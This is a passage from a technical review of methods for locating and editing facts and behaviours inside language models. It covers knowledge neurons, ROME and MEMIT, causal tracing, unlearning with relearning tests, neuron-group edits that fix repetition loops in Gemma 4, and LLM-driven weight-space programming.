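Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, objected that such neurons track patterns of word use more than facts. They ran the same search on grammar and found one BERT neuron for *these* and *those* and another for *this* and *that*. Silencing the plural neuron made other plural words such as *several* less likely. It also made *scattered* less likely, a word that can describe a singular noun but more often appears with plural ones. This is good evidence that the plural neuron tracks patterns of word use, but it only suggests that neurons for facts do the same.

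A bigger problem for anyone editing a model is that the edits are weak. Silencing grammar neurons changed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates of 1.7% to 47.9% from others who applied the method to newer models.

Researchers still use the scoring method. *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes DEPN, which uses integrated gradients to find neurons associated with private data. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a 2025 method that looks for factual neurons shared between languages. But most work on fact editing moved from single neurons to whole layers.

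### ROME and the rank-one update

That turn began with Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They located facts with causal tracing, which takes three runs of the model:

1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown" and record its internal vectors.
2. Add noise to the tokens of *Space Needle*, so that the model no longer predicts *Seattle*.
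3. Repeat the noisy run with one recorded vector put back, and measure how much of the probability of *Seattle* returns.

The noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring the vector at layer 15 for the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring a feed-forward output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention output. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of its name.

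Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the down projection $W$ of one such layer as a memory. The key $k$ is the vector of all the layer's neuron activations at the last token of the subject, and the stored value is the output $Wk$. The editor first searches for a value $v$ that would make the model give the new answer, then changes the matrix so that $k$ produces $v$:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v - Wk}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}.$$

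Here $C = KK^{\top}$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys that other text produces. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from Wikipedia. Of all the matrices that turn $k$ into $v$, the edited matrix changes the layer's output on the other text the least, measured by total squared difference.

A layer with three neurons and two output entries shows what happens to each neuron. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

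so that the layer outputs (2, 1). Suppose the new fact needs (2, 6). If the editor ignores other text and sets $C$ to the identity matrix, then $\Lambda$ is (0, 5)/5 = (0, 1), and

$$\hat W = W + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each neuron's column moves along the same vector, $\Lambda$, by an amount proportional to the neuron's entry in the key. Neuron 1's column moves twice as far as neuron 2's, and neuron 3's column does not change because the neuron is inactive for this subject.

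If other text instead produces the activations (1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), then $C^{-1}k$ is (2, 1, −2) and $\Lambda$ is still (0, 1). Neuron 3's column therefore changes from (2, 1) to (2, −1), even though the fact doesn't activate that neuron. The changes to neurons 1 and 3 cancel on the text that activates both, so the edit doesn't disturb that text. The total squared disturbance over the three patterns falls from 9 to 5.

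ROME therefore edits a direction rather than a neuron group. It chooses one vector to add to the layer's output and spreads the weight change across all the neurons, including some that the fact doesn't use. In a real layer, nearly every entry of $C^{-1}k$ will be nonzero, so nearly every column of the weight matrix changes. The change has the same form as a LoRA update with $r = 1$.

Meng and colleagues compared ROME with other methods on CounterFact, a set of false facts for a model to adopt, such as the Space Needle being in Paris. The figures are for 7,500 separate edits to GPT-2 XL.

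| Method | New answer more likely than old | Same, on rephrased prompts | Similar subjects keep the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The knowledge-neuron edits hardly worked, while ROME's edits still worked when the prompts were rephrased and did little damage to the model's answers about similar subjects. The test is lenient, though, because an edit counts as successful if the new answer becomes more likely than the old one, even if the model would write something else.

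MEMIT, the successor from the same group, spreads the update over several layers so that it can store many facts at once. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) reports that MEMIT has been shown to edit up to 10,000 facts.

### Tracing and the choice of layer

ROME edits a layer that tracing highlights on average, and its edits work, but this doesn't prove that tracing is a good guide for editing individual facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, recalled correctly.

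For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at each layer as the share of lost probability that was restored. In one example, noise cut the probability of *Seattle* from 0.923 to 0.001, so restoring it to 0.462 would score 0.5. They also edited each fact at nine layers, one at a time, and measured how far the new answer's probability rose towards 1.

At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and it was close to zero at most other layers. It should be positive if edits work best where the model stores the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

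ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects mostly its failure at the last layer. The other layers left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with measures that had more room to vary. For success on rephrased prompts, layer explained 27.9% of the variation, and layer and tracing together explained 30.3%. The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset, for locating facts by zeroing vectors, and for 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

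They then tried editing tasks that resemble tracing more closely, such as erasing a fact, strengthening it, or making the model give the right answer despite the noise. Tracing did best on the last of these, but even there it explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

Hase and colleagues suggest that a strong enough edit to one layer can override the information that several others wrote to the residual stream. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they acknowledge that swapping a transformer's layers around badly damages it, so it should matter where information enters the stream. Meng and colleagues had earlier conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact.

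The same problem arises with much smaller units. To make a model more truthful, *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) picked 24 attention heads at random and searched for the best edit to each. Five of these single-head edits worked as well as an edit to 16 heads chosen for their link to truthfulness. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence of where the behaviour comes from, as with the refusal edits of Eswar and colleagues.

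Some evidence supports the other side. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which edits models that handle images and text, credits part of its method's success to choosing layers separately for each fact. However, its main results compare whole methods that also differ in other ways. Causal tracing also correctly identified the last token of the subject as important, since ROME works better there than at other tokens. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that this token and the early-to-middle feed-forward layers matter for recall even in models that fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right.

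### Removing a fact instead of replacing it

Hase and colleagues judged an edit by the model's answer immediately afterwards. The location of an edit could still affect whether the old information is gone. That is the main concern in unlearning, which means removing private or dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, tested this in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of their tasks was to change which sport an athlete plays. They compared several ways of choosing which components to fine-tune:

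- Causal tracing and a faster approximation of it choose components by their effect on the final answer.
- Fact lookup chooses the feed-forward layers where information about the athlete's sport first appears. To find them, Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the sport from the activations after each layer, and picked the layers where its accuracy rose sharply.
- The controls were random components, all feed-forward layers, and the whole model.

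Tracing, fact lookup and the random control had the same number of trainable weights. All the methods could change the answer to the original prompt, but when the same question was put in a multiple-choice format, the fact-lookup edits produced the new answer at a rate more than 40 percentage points higher than any other method's.

The relearning test is the most relevant to removal. Guo and colleagues retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the edited athletes, then tested them on the other half. After edits chosen by causal tracing, up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts came back, compared with about 20% after fact-lookup edits. Classifiers could also still recover the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers of the models edited by tracing. This is probably because tracing favours later components that turn stored information into an answer. Changing those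 components blocks one route to the fact but leaves the fact itself in place.

This is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result, and Guo and colleagues say their experiments confirm the doubts about causal tracing. They add that a different way of locating facts does help, if the test is demanding enough. But relearning distinguished the methods only on the athlete task, because on the others it was too easy or too hard whatever the method. For CounterFact, they had to find the lookup layers with a different, more laborious analysis. And their units were weight matrices of whole feed-forward layers, so the experiment doesn't show that an editor could find the right neurons within them.

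In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted information in language models so that they would know which weights held it. They further trained models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on invented people's details, such as phone numbers and driver's licences. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's data update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. Leading unlearning methods suppressed the planted details in the models' answers but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could bring the details back. When the researchers limited a simple gradient method to the right weights, it removed the details well and resisted the attacks.

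This is the best evidence that knowing the location helps with removal. But ordinary training doesn't keep different people's details in separate weights, so in an ordinary model those details may be spread out or share weights with other knowledge. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that, with the data and unlearning algorithms held fixed, models that kept different knowledge more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain. Choosing weights better therefore can't remove all the damage from an edit, because some of it depends on the model.

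### How edited facts fail

An edit can change a model's answer about one fact but leave its answers about related facts inconsistent with the change. If an editor changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model's answer about where he studied should also change from Dublin to Boston. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects. Niu and colleagues report that editing methods succeed on about 90% of rephrased questions but only about 50% of questions that depend on a consequence of the edit.

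In their own examples with ROME, they edited GPT-2 XL to give Rome as Canada's capital. The model then completed "The capital of Canada is" with *Rome*, but it still called Ottawa the capital of Canada when a sentence began with *Ottawa*. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache and a dentist for tooth pain.

The way ROME works makes these failures likely. The edit depends on a key computed from particular tokens, and *tooth pain* produces a different key from *toothache*. Meng and colleagues point out that the two directions of a fact need two edits, because the model stores them separately. In the Boston example, the editor chooses $v$ to make the model output *Harvard*, but nothing ensures that $v$ resembles the vector that later layers would normally use to look up Harvard's city. Putting the new fact in the prompt avoids this problem, and the 2026 paper on multimodal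 editing found that a method of this kind handled consequences better than changes to the weights.

Many edits in the same weights also interfere with one another. A layer with $n$ neurons has at most $n$ independent keys, so one down projection in Llama 3.1 8B can store at most 14,336 arbitrary new facts exactly, even if the editor gives up everything else stored there. In practice the damage starts much earlier. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025) reports that MEMIT and similar methods get much worse as edits accumulate, especially beyond tens of thousands. At a small scale, making edits in stages needn't hurt. When Guo and colleagues edited 64 facts in four batches of 16, the results on multiple-choice questions were slightly more robust than the average of their results for editing 16 or 64 facts at once.

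A few edits can still do a lot of damage on a strict task. In *Precise and Interpretable Editing of Code Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Xue, Bolik and colleagues (2026) tried to correct four common errors that CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, makes when translating Java functions into the programming language D. They ran unit tests on 600 translations before and after the edits. ROME fixed 30% of the targeted failures but broke 16% of the translations that had been right, and overall accuracy fell from 57.5% to 57.3%. MEMIT lowered it to 47.2%, and PMET, a later refinement, lowered it to 40.0%.

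Some standard tests would have missed such damage. On one, GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of unrelated questions correctly both before and after ROME edits. The other three quarters of its answers were already wrong, so an edit could have changed all of them to other wrong answers without affecting the score. Wan and colleagues instead check whether each unrelated answer stays the same.

Many tests also use teacher forcing, which supplies the correct beginning of the answer while the model predicts the rest, so a model that would start its answer wrongly can still do well. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites QAEdit, a 2025 benchmark on which edits succeeded less often when models were asked natural questions, wrote their answers freely, or received one edit after another.

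### Protecting what the model already stores

Locating a fact in the model and editing it there is still a mainstream approach, according to *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026). Recent versions do more to protect other knowledge. For example, AlphaEdit (2025) restricts each update to the null space of the existing keys, meaning the directions in which those keys have no component.

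In the example with three neurons, suppose other text produces only the activations (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). Adding (2.5, 0, −2.5) to the second row of $W$ stores the new fact and leaves the output for both patterns unchanged. If other text also produces (1, 0, 0), the three patterns span all three dimensions, and any edit changes the output for at least one of them. A real layer has processed far more patterns than it has neurons, so an editor has to treat rarely used directions as if they were unused, and these become scarcer as edits accumulate.

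Wan and colleagues add one neuron and leave the existing weights unchanged. A second network generates the new neuron's weights for each question. Their method did better overall than MEMIT, PMET and plain fine-tuning at all four scales they tried, from 1,024 to 10,000 edits.

Xue and colleagues have come closest to editing a neuron group. They replaced one feed-forward layer of CodeLlama with a transcoder, a wider layer trained to imitate the original with only a few neurons active at a time. They then calculated the ROME update but applied it only to neurons whose activation exceeded a threshold. Correcting all four error types changed 69 of the 16,384 neurons. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.0%, but 6.9% of the translations that had been right became wrong.

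That is much better than ROME's result on the original layer. But the main comparison doesn't apply the unrestricted update to the transcoder, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from editing few neurons and how much from the neurons having narrower roles. In a blind rating of 50 neurons from each layer, Xue and colleagues judged 33 of the transcoder's neurons interpretable and only 4 of the original layer's. Simpler methods also helped. For example, showing the model a few examples in the prompt raised accuracy from 57.5% to 61.3%.

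### Lessons for neuron groups

The group with the highest attribution score may not be the best one to edit when replacing a behaviour. The score indicates what the model uses now, and Hase and colleagues' result suggests that this can be a poor guide to where an edit will work. It is safer to try the same edit on several candidate groups and on matched random controls, then choose based on the results on new prompts.

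Location matters more when an editor wants to remove a behaviour, because anything the editor misses may allow the behaviour to return. Relearning is a good test of this and works unchanged for groups of neurons. An editor can delete a group, retrain the model on half of the examples of the unwanted behaviour, and see whether the other half comes back. Questions about consequences are worth adding for the same reason.

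The idea that an edit can work almost anywhere applies less well to neurons than to layers. A neuron that is silent on a prompt contributes nothing, so changing its output column can't affect the model's output on that prompt. When Xue and colleagues applied their update only to the 16,237 transcoder neurons that were silent on the prompts used for the edits, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 58.5%. The neurons in an edited group must at least be active where the behaviour occurs.

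ROME's success is also weak evidence for editing small groups, because ROME can use every neuron in the layer to limit side effects. Suppose an editor may change only neurons 1 and 2 in the small example, with all three patterns of other text present. The best possible edit then causes a squared disturbance of 8.3, compared with 5 when neuron 3 can change too. With only two patterns present, the edit that left both intact had to change neuron 3. Restricting an edit to a group can never reduce this disturbance and usually increases it. Small groups must therefore have some other advantage, such as being easier to understand, test and reverse.

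Facts may be an unusually easy case, because the last token of a fact's subject gives the editor a key, while a habit such as flattering the user has no such token. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the components behind a task move during fine-tuning, and that attention matrices move much more than feed-forward ones. They argue that locating components before updating them looks effective largely because researchers test it on factual tasks, which depend mostly on feed-forward layers. They tracked whole weight matrices, so individual neurons may shift more than their results suggest. An editor who retrains a group, instead of deleting it, should therefore repeat the search afterwards to check that the behaviour still depends on the same neurons.

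## Changing a group of neurons

After choosing a group of neurons, an editor can delete, rescale, reverse or retrain it, restore its old weights, or leave it unchanged and add a new neuron beside it. These operations differ in how much they change the model and in what the editor must know beforehand.

### The operations

A feed-forward layer outputs the sum of its neurons' contributions, $g_i w_i$, where $g_i$ is a neuron's activation and $w_i$ its output column. Multiplying the columns of a group $S$ by a factor $s$ changes the layer's output by

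$$\Delta m = (s-1)\sum_{i \in S} g_i w_i.$$

The other operations replace the contribution or add a new one. In the table, a superscript 0 marks values from before fine-tuning and a prime marks retrained values.

| Operation | Neuron's contribution afterwards | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the column | 0 | Removing a behaviour when the group does little else |
| Scale the column ($s > 0$) | $s\,g_i w_i$ | Weakening or strengthening a group that has other uses |
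| Reverse the sign ($s < 0$) | $s\,g_i w_i$ | Behaviours that survive deletion because other neurons take over |
| Restore the old weights | $g_i^0 w_i^0$ | Undoing part of a fine-tuning run |
| Retrain only the group | $g_i' w_i'$ | Cases where the editor has examples but doesn't know the right values |
| Add a neuron | $g_i w_i$ as before, plus $g_{\text{new}} w_{\text{new}}$ | Adding a response while leaving the existing weights alone |

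The first three operations change only a neuron's output weights, so it still fires on the same inputs. Multiplying a column by −1 changes the output twice as much as deleting it. Reversal can therefore overcome compensation by other neurons, but it also does more damage where the neuron was useful. Scaling is the easiest to tune and undo, because the editor adjusts one number and can divide by it later.

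Restoring old weights requires a copy of the model from before fine-tuning. Restoring them is simple after LoRA fine-tuning, because each neuron has its own row in one of the two thin matrices, and setting that row to zero removes the neuron's update. The neuron may still behave differently from before, because fine-tuning the layers below it changed its inputs.

To retrain a group, the editor runs ordinary gradient descent but updates only that group's weights. If training includes the gate and up weights, it can change when the neurons fire as well as what they write, and earlier descriptions of the neurons may no longer apply.

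An editor who adds a neuron can choose both the inputs it responds to and the vector it adds. Suppose the layer should add a vector $d$ whenever its input is close to a vector $h^*$. The editor can point the new neuron's gate and up weights along $h^*$, scaled so that $h^*$ produces a gate value of 10 and an up value of 1, and set the output column to $d/10$. The neuron then adds almost exactly $d$ on $h^*$ and nothing on inputs at right angles to it. On an input of the same length whose cosine with $h^*$ is 0.5, the gate value is 5 and the up value is 0.5, so the neuron still adds about a quarter of $d$. At a cosine of 0.1, it adds less than 1% of $d$. The new neuron therefore changes the model's behaviour on inputs similar to $h^*$, even though the existing weights stay the same.

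Wan and colleagues' method for storing facts adds a neuron in this way. An extra neuron changes the size of the layer, which standard software may not support. An editor can avoid this problem by overwriting a neuron that is almost always inactive.

### Repetition loops in Gemma 4

*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests several of these operations on a real fault in Google's Gemma 4 models, which sometimes get stuck repeating themselves when a user asks for a long factual list. E2B, the smallest of the four models edited, listed 47 constellations mostly correctly and then gave *Volans* for each of the remaining 41 entries. Other answers repeated one short phrase until they reached the length limit.

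The usual remedy is a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens, but it also discourages repetition that a correct answer needs. With a penalty of 1.30, at least 20 of 30 programs written by the E4B model contained invalid code, such as the invented command *writable!* instead of *writeln!* in the programming language Rust. A penalty of 1.15 caused no such errors in the same test.

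To find neurons to edit, the researchers gave each model eight list prompts with eight random seeds, both with and without thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning first. This produced 128 answers per model, each up to 1,536 tokens long. An automatic detector flagged answers that fell into repetitive loops. In a blind comparison with human judgements of 81 answers, the detector caught 82% of the repetitive ones, and 88% of the answers it flagged were repetitive.

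They then took one looping answer from each model and set the output of each attention and feed-forward layer to zero in turn, measuring how the probability of the next token in the loop changed. Within promising layers, they scored every neuron by gradient times activation:

$$\Delta_n = -\sum_p g_n(p)\,\frac{\partial \log P(t)}{\partial g_n(p)}.$$

Here $p$ runs over token positions and $t$ is the loop token. The score estimates how much zeroing the neuron's column would change the log-probability of $t$. If a neuron has an activation of 2 at one position, and each unit of activation raises the log-probability by 0.3, that position contributes −0.6 to the score. A negative score indicates that the neuron supports the loop.

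The 26B model is a mixture of experts, so the researchers ranked experts instead, looking for ones that the router chose much more often inside a loop than before it. The three they picked were chosen for under 6% of tokens before the loop and over 60% inside it. Finally, they edited the top candidates in every model and generated complete answers to see which edits worked.

| Model | Selected edit | Looping answers out of 128, before → after |
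|---|---|---|
| E2B | Neuron 3513 in layer 10 × −0.8, neuron 3838 in layer 12 × 3 | 13 → 0 |
| E4B | Three neurons in layer 18 zeroed | 14 → 2 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons in layer 36 zeroed | 14 → 1 |
| 26B | Three experts in layers 21 and 22 switched off | 10 → 3 |

Reversing a neuron can be worth the risks when zeroing is not enough, as in E2B. Zeroing the three neurons in layer 10 that most supported the loop still left four answers looping on other constellations, so other neurons could evidently sustain the loop too. Multiplying neuron 3513 alone by −1 removed all 13 loops but lowered the score on a test of instruction following by 2.6 points. With a factor of −0.8 and the second neuron strengthened, no score on five general benchmarks fell by more than 0.74 points.

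For the 31B edit, Lazaridis and colleagues combined the top 1,000 neurons for a prompt about the television series *Firefly* with the top 100 for one about *The Wire*; 38 neurons were in both sets. With thinking on, zeroing all 1,062 neurons reduced the loops from 13 of 64 to 0. Zeroing only neurons that ranked highly for both prompts left at least nine loops, so choosing the neurons common to several examples of a fault worked poorly here. The 1,062 neurons look more like several prompt-specific sets than one group with a single function.

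### The layer that works best

In E2B, the layer ablation identified the wrong place to edit. At one point in a loop, the model gave the beginning of *Scorpius* a probability of 0.99997. Zeroing layer 13's feed-forward output reduced this to 0.017, and zeroing layer 15's reduced it to 0.002. But deleting loop-supporting neurons in layer 15 was worse than doing nothing, because the model settled on another constellation.

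The edit that worked was in layer 10, where the ablation showed almost no effect. Zeroing neuron 3513 at that position changed the probability of the loop word by less than 0.0001. The researchers think the neuron gives a small push at each of hundreds of tokens, gradually steering the answer into a loop. A test at a single token can't detect this. Hase and colleagues found a similar gap between localization and editing for facts, but here a plausible explanation is that layers 13 to 15 write the repeated word after the model is already stuck, while layer 10 affects whether it gets stuck.

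In E4B and 31B, the initial ablation identified the layers that the researchers later edited. When they repeated it on six looping answers per model, the strongest layer was never the edited one. The neuron rankings were also unstable between answers to the same prompt, with an average rank correlation of 0.06 in E4B and 0.12 in 31B. The top 100 neurons overlapped by 10% and 21%, respectively.

Two random lists of 100 would overlap by about 1% or less in layers of this size, so the top of the ranking contains some signal. But starting from a different looping answer would produce a mostly different group. The researchers therefore use the scores only to find candidates, and they judge the edits by complete answers.

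### Held-out answers and random controls

The researchers next froze the four edits and tested them on new random seeds and six new prompts. Four of the prompts reworded earlier ones, and the other two asked for US states and chemical elements. Across 384 pairs of answers, loops fell from 46 to 12. As a control, the researchers made five random edits per model, using the same operations on the same number of units in the same layers. The table gives the number of looping answers out of 48.

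| Model | Thinking | Before | Selected edit | Random edits: mean (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | On | 0 | 1 | 0.6 (0–2) |
| E2B | Off | 6 | 0 | 4.0 (3–5) |
| E4B | On | 9 | 2 | 6.4 (4–8) |
| E4B | Off | 9 | 0 | 8.2 (7–10) |
| 31B | On | 13 | 3 | 8.4 (5–11) |
| 31B | Off | 0 | 0 | 0.2 (0–1) |
| 26B | On | 5 | 2 | 2.4 (1–4) |
| 26B | Off | 4 | 4 | 3.2 (2–5) |

The selected edits clearly beat the random ones for E4B with and without thinking, for 31B with thinking, and for E2B without thinking. For 26B, switching off three random experts worked about as well as switching off the chosen three. The remaining two settings had too few loops to remove.

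Random edits also reduced loops overall, from 46 to an average of about 33, which is over a third of the reduction from the selected edits. Some of this may be chance, but a loop can also depend on a single word choice, and any change to the model may be enough to avoid it. Without the random edits as controls, an editor would have credited the chosen neurons with the whole reduction from the selected edits.

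All 46 original loops came from the four reworded prompts, which limits how far the result generalizes. When the researchers allowed for variation between prompts as well as between answers, the overall reduction was 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 18.0. The 95% interval for each individual model included zero.

The main single-neuron edit removed all 13 of E2B's loops on the original prompts, but it worked poorly on the new ones, where it fixed five loops and caused three, reducing the total from 6 to 4. The two-neuron edit left only one loop but made other answers worse. With thinking on, the share of answers that ended naturally fell from 92% to 69%, and lists had about 13 fewer distinct items on average. With the random edits, 88% of answers ended naturally, so the damage came from this particular edit rather than from disturbing any two neurons.

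The best result was in E4B, where changing three of its 430,080 neurons reduced held-out loops from 18 to 2 out of 96 and left its lists as complete as before. Separate benchmarks showed no detectable regression in any of the four models, though they could have missed a drop of several points.

### Longer answers and a comparison with training

The researchers gave each model 48 runs on the three hardest prompts, with thinking on and no repetition penalty. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, the edits still worked in the two smaller models, but in the larger ones they mostly replaced one failure with another.

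| Model | Exact loops, before → after | Endless self-correction | Ended naturally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B | 17 → 6 | 17 → 29 | 14 → 9 |
| 31B | 24 → 10 | 6 → 26 | 16 → 10 |

An edited model could spend thousands of tokens revising the same episode title instead of repeating a phrase. A likely reason is that the model hasn't learned the title, and deleting neurons can't supply it. The 31B edit also disrupted a useful behavior. Before the edit, the model often checked its list of constellations letter by letter and then finished. At the shorter limit, it completed the list in five of eight runs before the edit and in one afterwards. Counting only exact loops would have made both edits look successful.

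Lazaridis and colleagues also compared editing with a training method that teaches a model to avoid the first token of a loop. On 400 prompts for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, reversing 100 neurons reduced loops from 181 to 104, and training removed all 181. The methods differed less in the number of answers that ended naturally, which rose from 95 to 166 after the edit and to 189 after training.

Training for longer cut the model's accuracy on school mathematics from 88% to 15%. For E4B, the training method produced too little usable data, and the number of held-out loops stayed at 18, whereas the three-neuron edit had reduced it to 2. A small edit is therefore most attractive when suitable training data are scarce; otherwise, training is the stronger baseline.

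### Weight-space programming

An editor can ask a language model to design the edit instead of following a fixed search procedure. In weight-space programming, a language model inspects another network's weights and writes code that changes them, without training the network by gradient descent. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2, 2026) introduced the approach.

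Their main example also concerns loops. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model, rarely finishes its reasoning in thinking mode. About 93% of its answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the model's weights and 50 chances to run the model on batches of practice problems. Astra's edit changed 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that reached the limit fell to 33%.

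The edit applies to a neuron group, since it changes the output columns of 64 neurons in each of two layers. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, reconstructed it from the published weights. For a column $w_i$ in the group and a unit vector $u$,

$$w_i' = w_i - 6\,(u \cdot w_i)\,u.$$

If a column has a component of 0.2 along $u$, the edit changes that component to −1.0 and leaves the rest of the column alone. The group determines which neurons change, and $u$ determines which part of their output changes. As in E2B, the edit reverses a signal instead of deleting it. Syed found that the 64 neurons wrote 40–56% more along $u$ in looping answers than in finished ones, so the signal appears to be related to the loops.

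That doesn't prove that Astra understood the network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) cautions that an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, praises the original team for releasing all their logs but notes that some of the post's other experiments rest on three or four correct answers about toy problems.

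The post also lacked a comparison with random edits of the same size. *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison for a different model and task. An agent running on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash edited a small mathematics model to make its answers match the notation of reference solutions more closely. On second-order differential equations, the agent's edits raised the score, which runs from 0 to 1, by 0.09 to 0.13. Random edits of the same size changed it by at most about 0.007. Keeping one of the agent's groups of 64 neurons but writing a random direction into their columns also had almost no effect. The result therefore depended on what the edit made the neurons write, and choosing the right neurons was not enough.

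### Different edits for the same loops

Within weeks, several researchers had repaired the loops in Qwen3.5-0.8B by changing other parts of the model. The unedited model scores about 7–8% in all these experiments. The grading rules differ slightly, so small gaps in score between the rows mean little.

| Editor | What changed | Weights changed | MATH-500 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra (Takehi and colleagues) | 128 neurons in two middle layers | 131,072 | 48.1% |
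| Claude (Kundu) | Final rescaling step and the vectors of five tokens | 6,144 | 58.1% |
| Astra (Hu and colleagues) | One neuron in the last layer | 1,023 | 37.8% |
| Gradient descent (Syed) | Scattered weights, mostly in four early attention channels | 1,398 | 45.7% |

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Claude's best edit, which included no neuron group, reduced the final rescaling of the residual stream to 0.68 of its strength, making the edited model's choice of words more random. The edit also made *Wait*, the word that usually began another round of doubt, less likely, and the marker that ends the reasoning more likely.

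The extra randomness alone raised the score to 20.9%, which accounts for a little over a quarter of the gain. With 10 practice runs, Claude reached 51.4%, compared with 12.3% for Astra. The comparison isn't quite even, because Kundu gave Claude summaries of the model's activations, which Astra may not have had.

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, ran Astra's search three times on this model and task. All three runs edited the last layer's down-projection matrix. One changed 1,023 weights in a single neuron's column and raised accuracy by 29.5 points. Another changed about a million weights and raised it by 5.0, and the third changed nearly two million and raised it by 27.3. The number of changed weights was a poor predictor of the gain in accuracy.

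The method is also unreliable. Astra kept the original weights in six of 16 searches, which covered seven benchmarks and two model sizes. In one case, a candidate edit to the larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, raised the practice mathematics score by 29.7 points but lowered the held-out score by 0.35.

### A gradient edit in four columns

Syed's experiment is the most useful one for comparing groups with single weights, because the method was free to choose weights anywhere in the model's main matrices. It had three steps:

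1. Collect 7,111 correct answers that the model gave to practice problems with thinking mode off, and rewrite them in the format of thinking mode.
2. Add up the absolute gradient of every weight on a sample of these answers, and select the weights with the largest totals.
3. Train only the selected weights and freeze the rest.

With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the unedited model scored 15.4% on MATH-500. Training 140 weights raised this to 39.0%, and training 1,398 raised it to 42.9%. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights gave only 16.3%.

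Of the 1,398 weights selected from hundreds of millions, 888 (64%) were in four columns. These columns belong to attention channels, which aren't feed-forward neurons but work in a similar way, since each has an activation that multiplies its column. When Syed trained only these four columns, in full and from scratch, the model scored 44.9%, slightly more than with the scattered edit. Training four random columns from the same matrices gave 20.5%.

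Testing the two parts of the scattered edit separately would badly underestimate its full effect. Changing only the 888 weights inside the four columns let the model finish about 60 of 500 answers, and changing only the other 510 weights let it finish about 65. Changing all of them let it finish 342. Syed suggests that the push towards finishing works only above a threshold.

The combined gain in accuracy, however, was almost equal to the sum of the separate gains. The two parts raised the score by 9.5 and 17.3 points separately and by 27.5 together. The score evidently includes correct answers in unfinished reasoning, since the unedited model got 15.4% while finishing only one or two answers. Whether a group shows synergy can therefore depend on the measure used.

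The 888 trained weights did poorly alone because training had adjusted them to work with the other 510. Training only the same four columns found different values that were sufficient on their own. So deleting or isolating part of an existing edit is a poor test of whether that part of the network could support a new edit.

The four channels turned out to be special because they hardly vary. Like Llama 3.1 8B, this model has no bias terms in which to store a constant vector. If a channel always has an activation close to its mean $\mu_c$, changing its column by $\Delta_c$ adds almost the same vector everywhere. For the edited channels in one layer, the total is

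$$b = \sum_c \mu_c\,\Delta_c.$$

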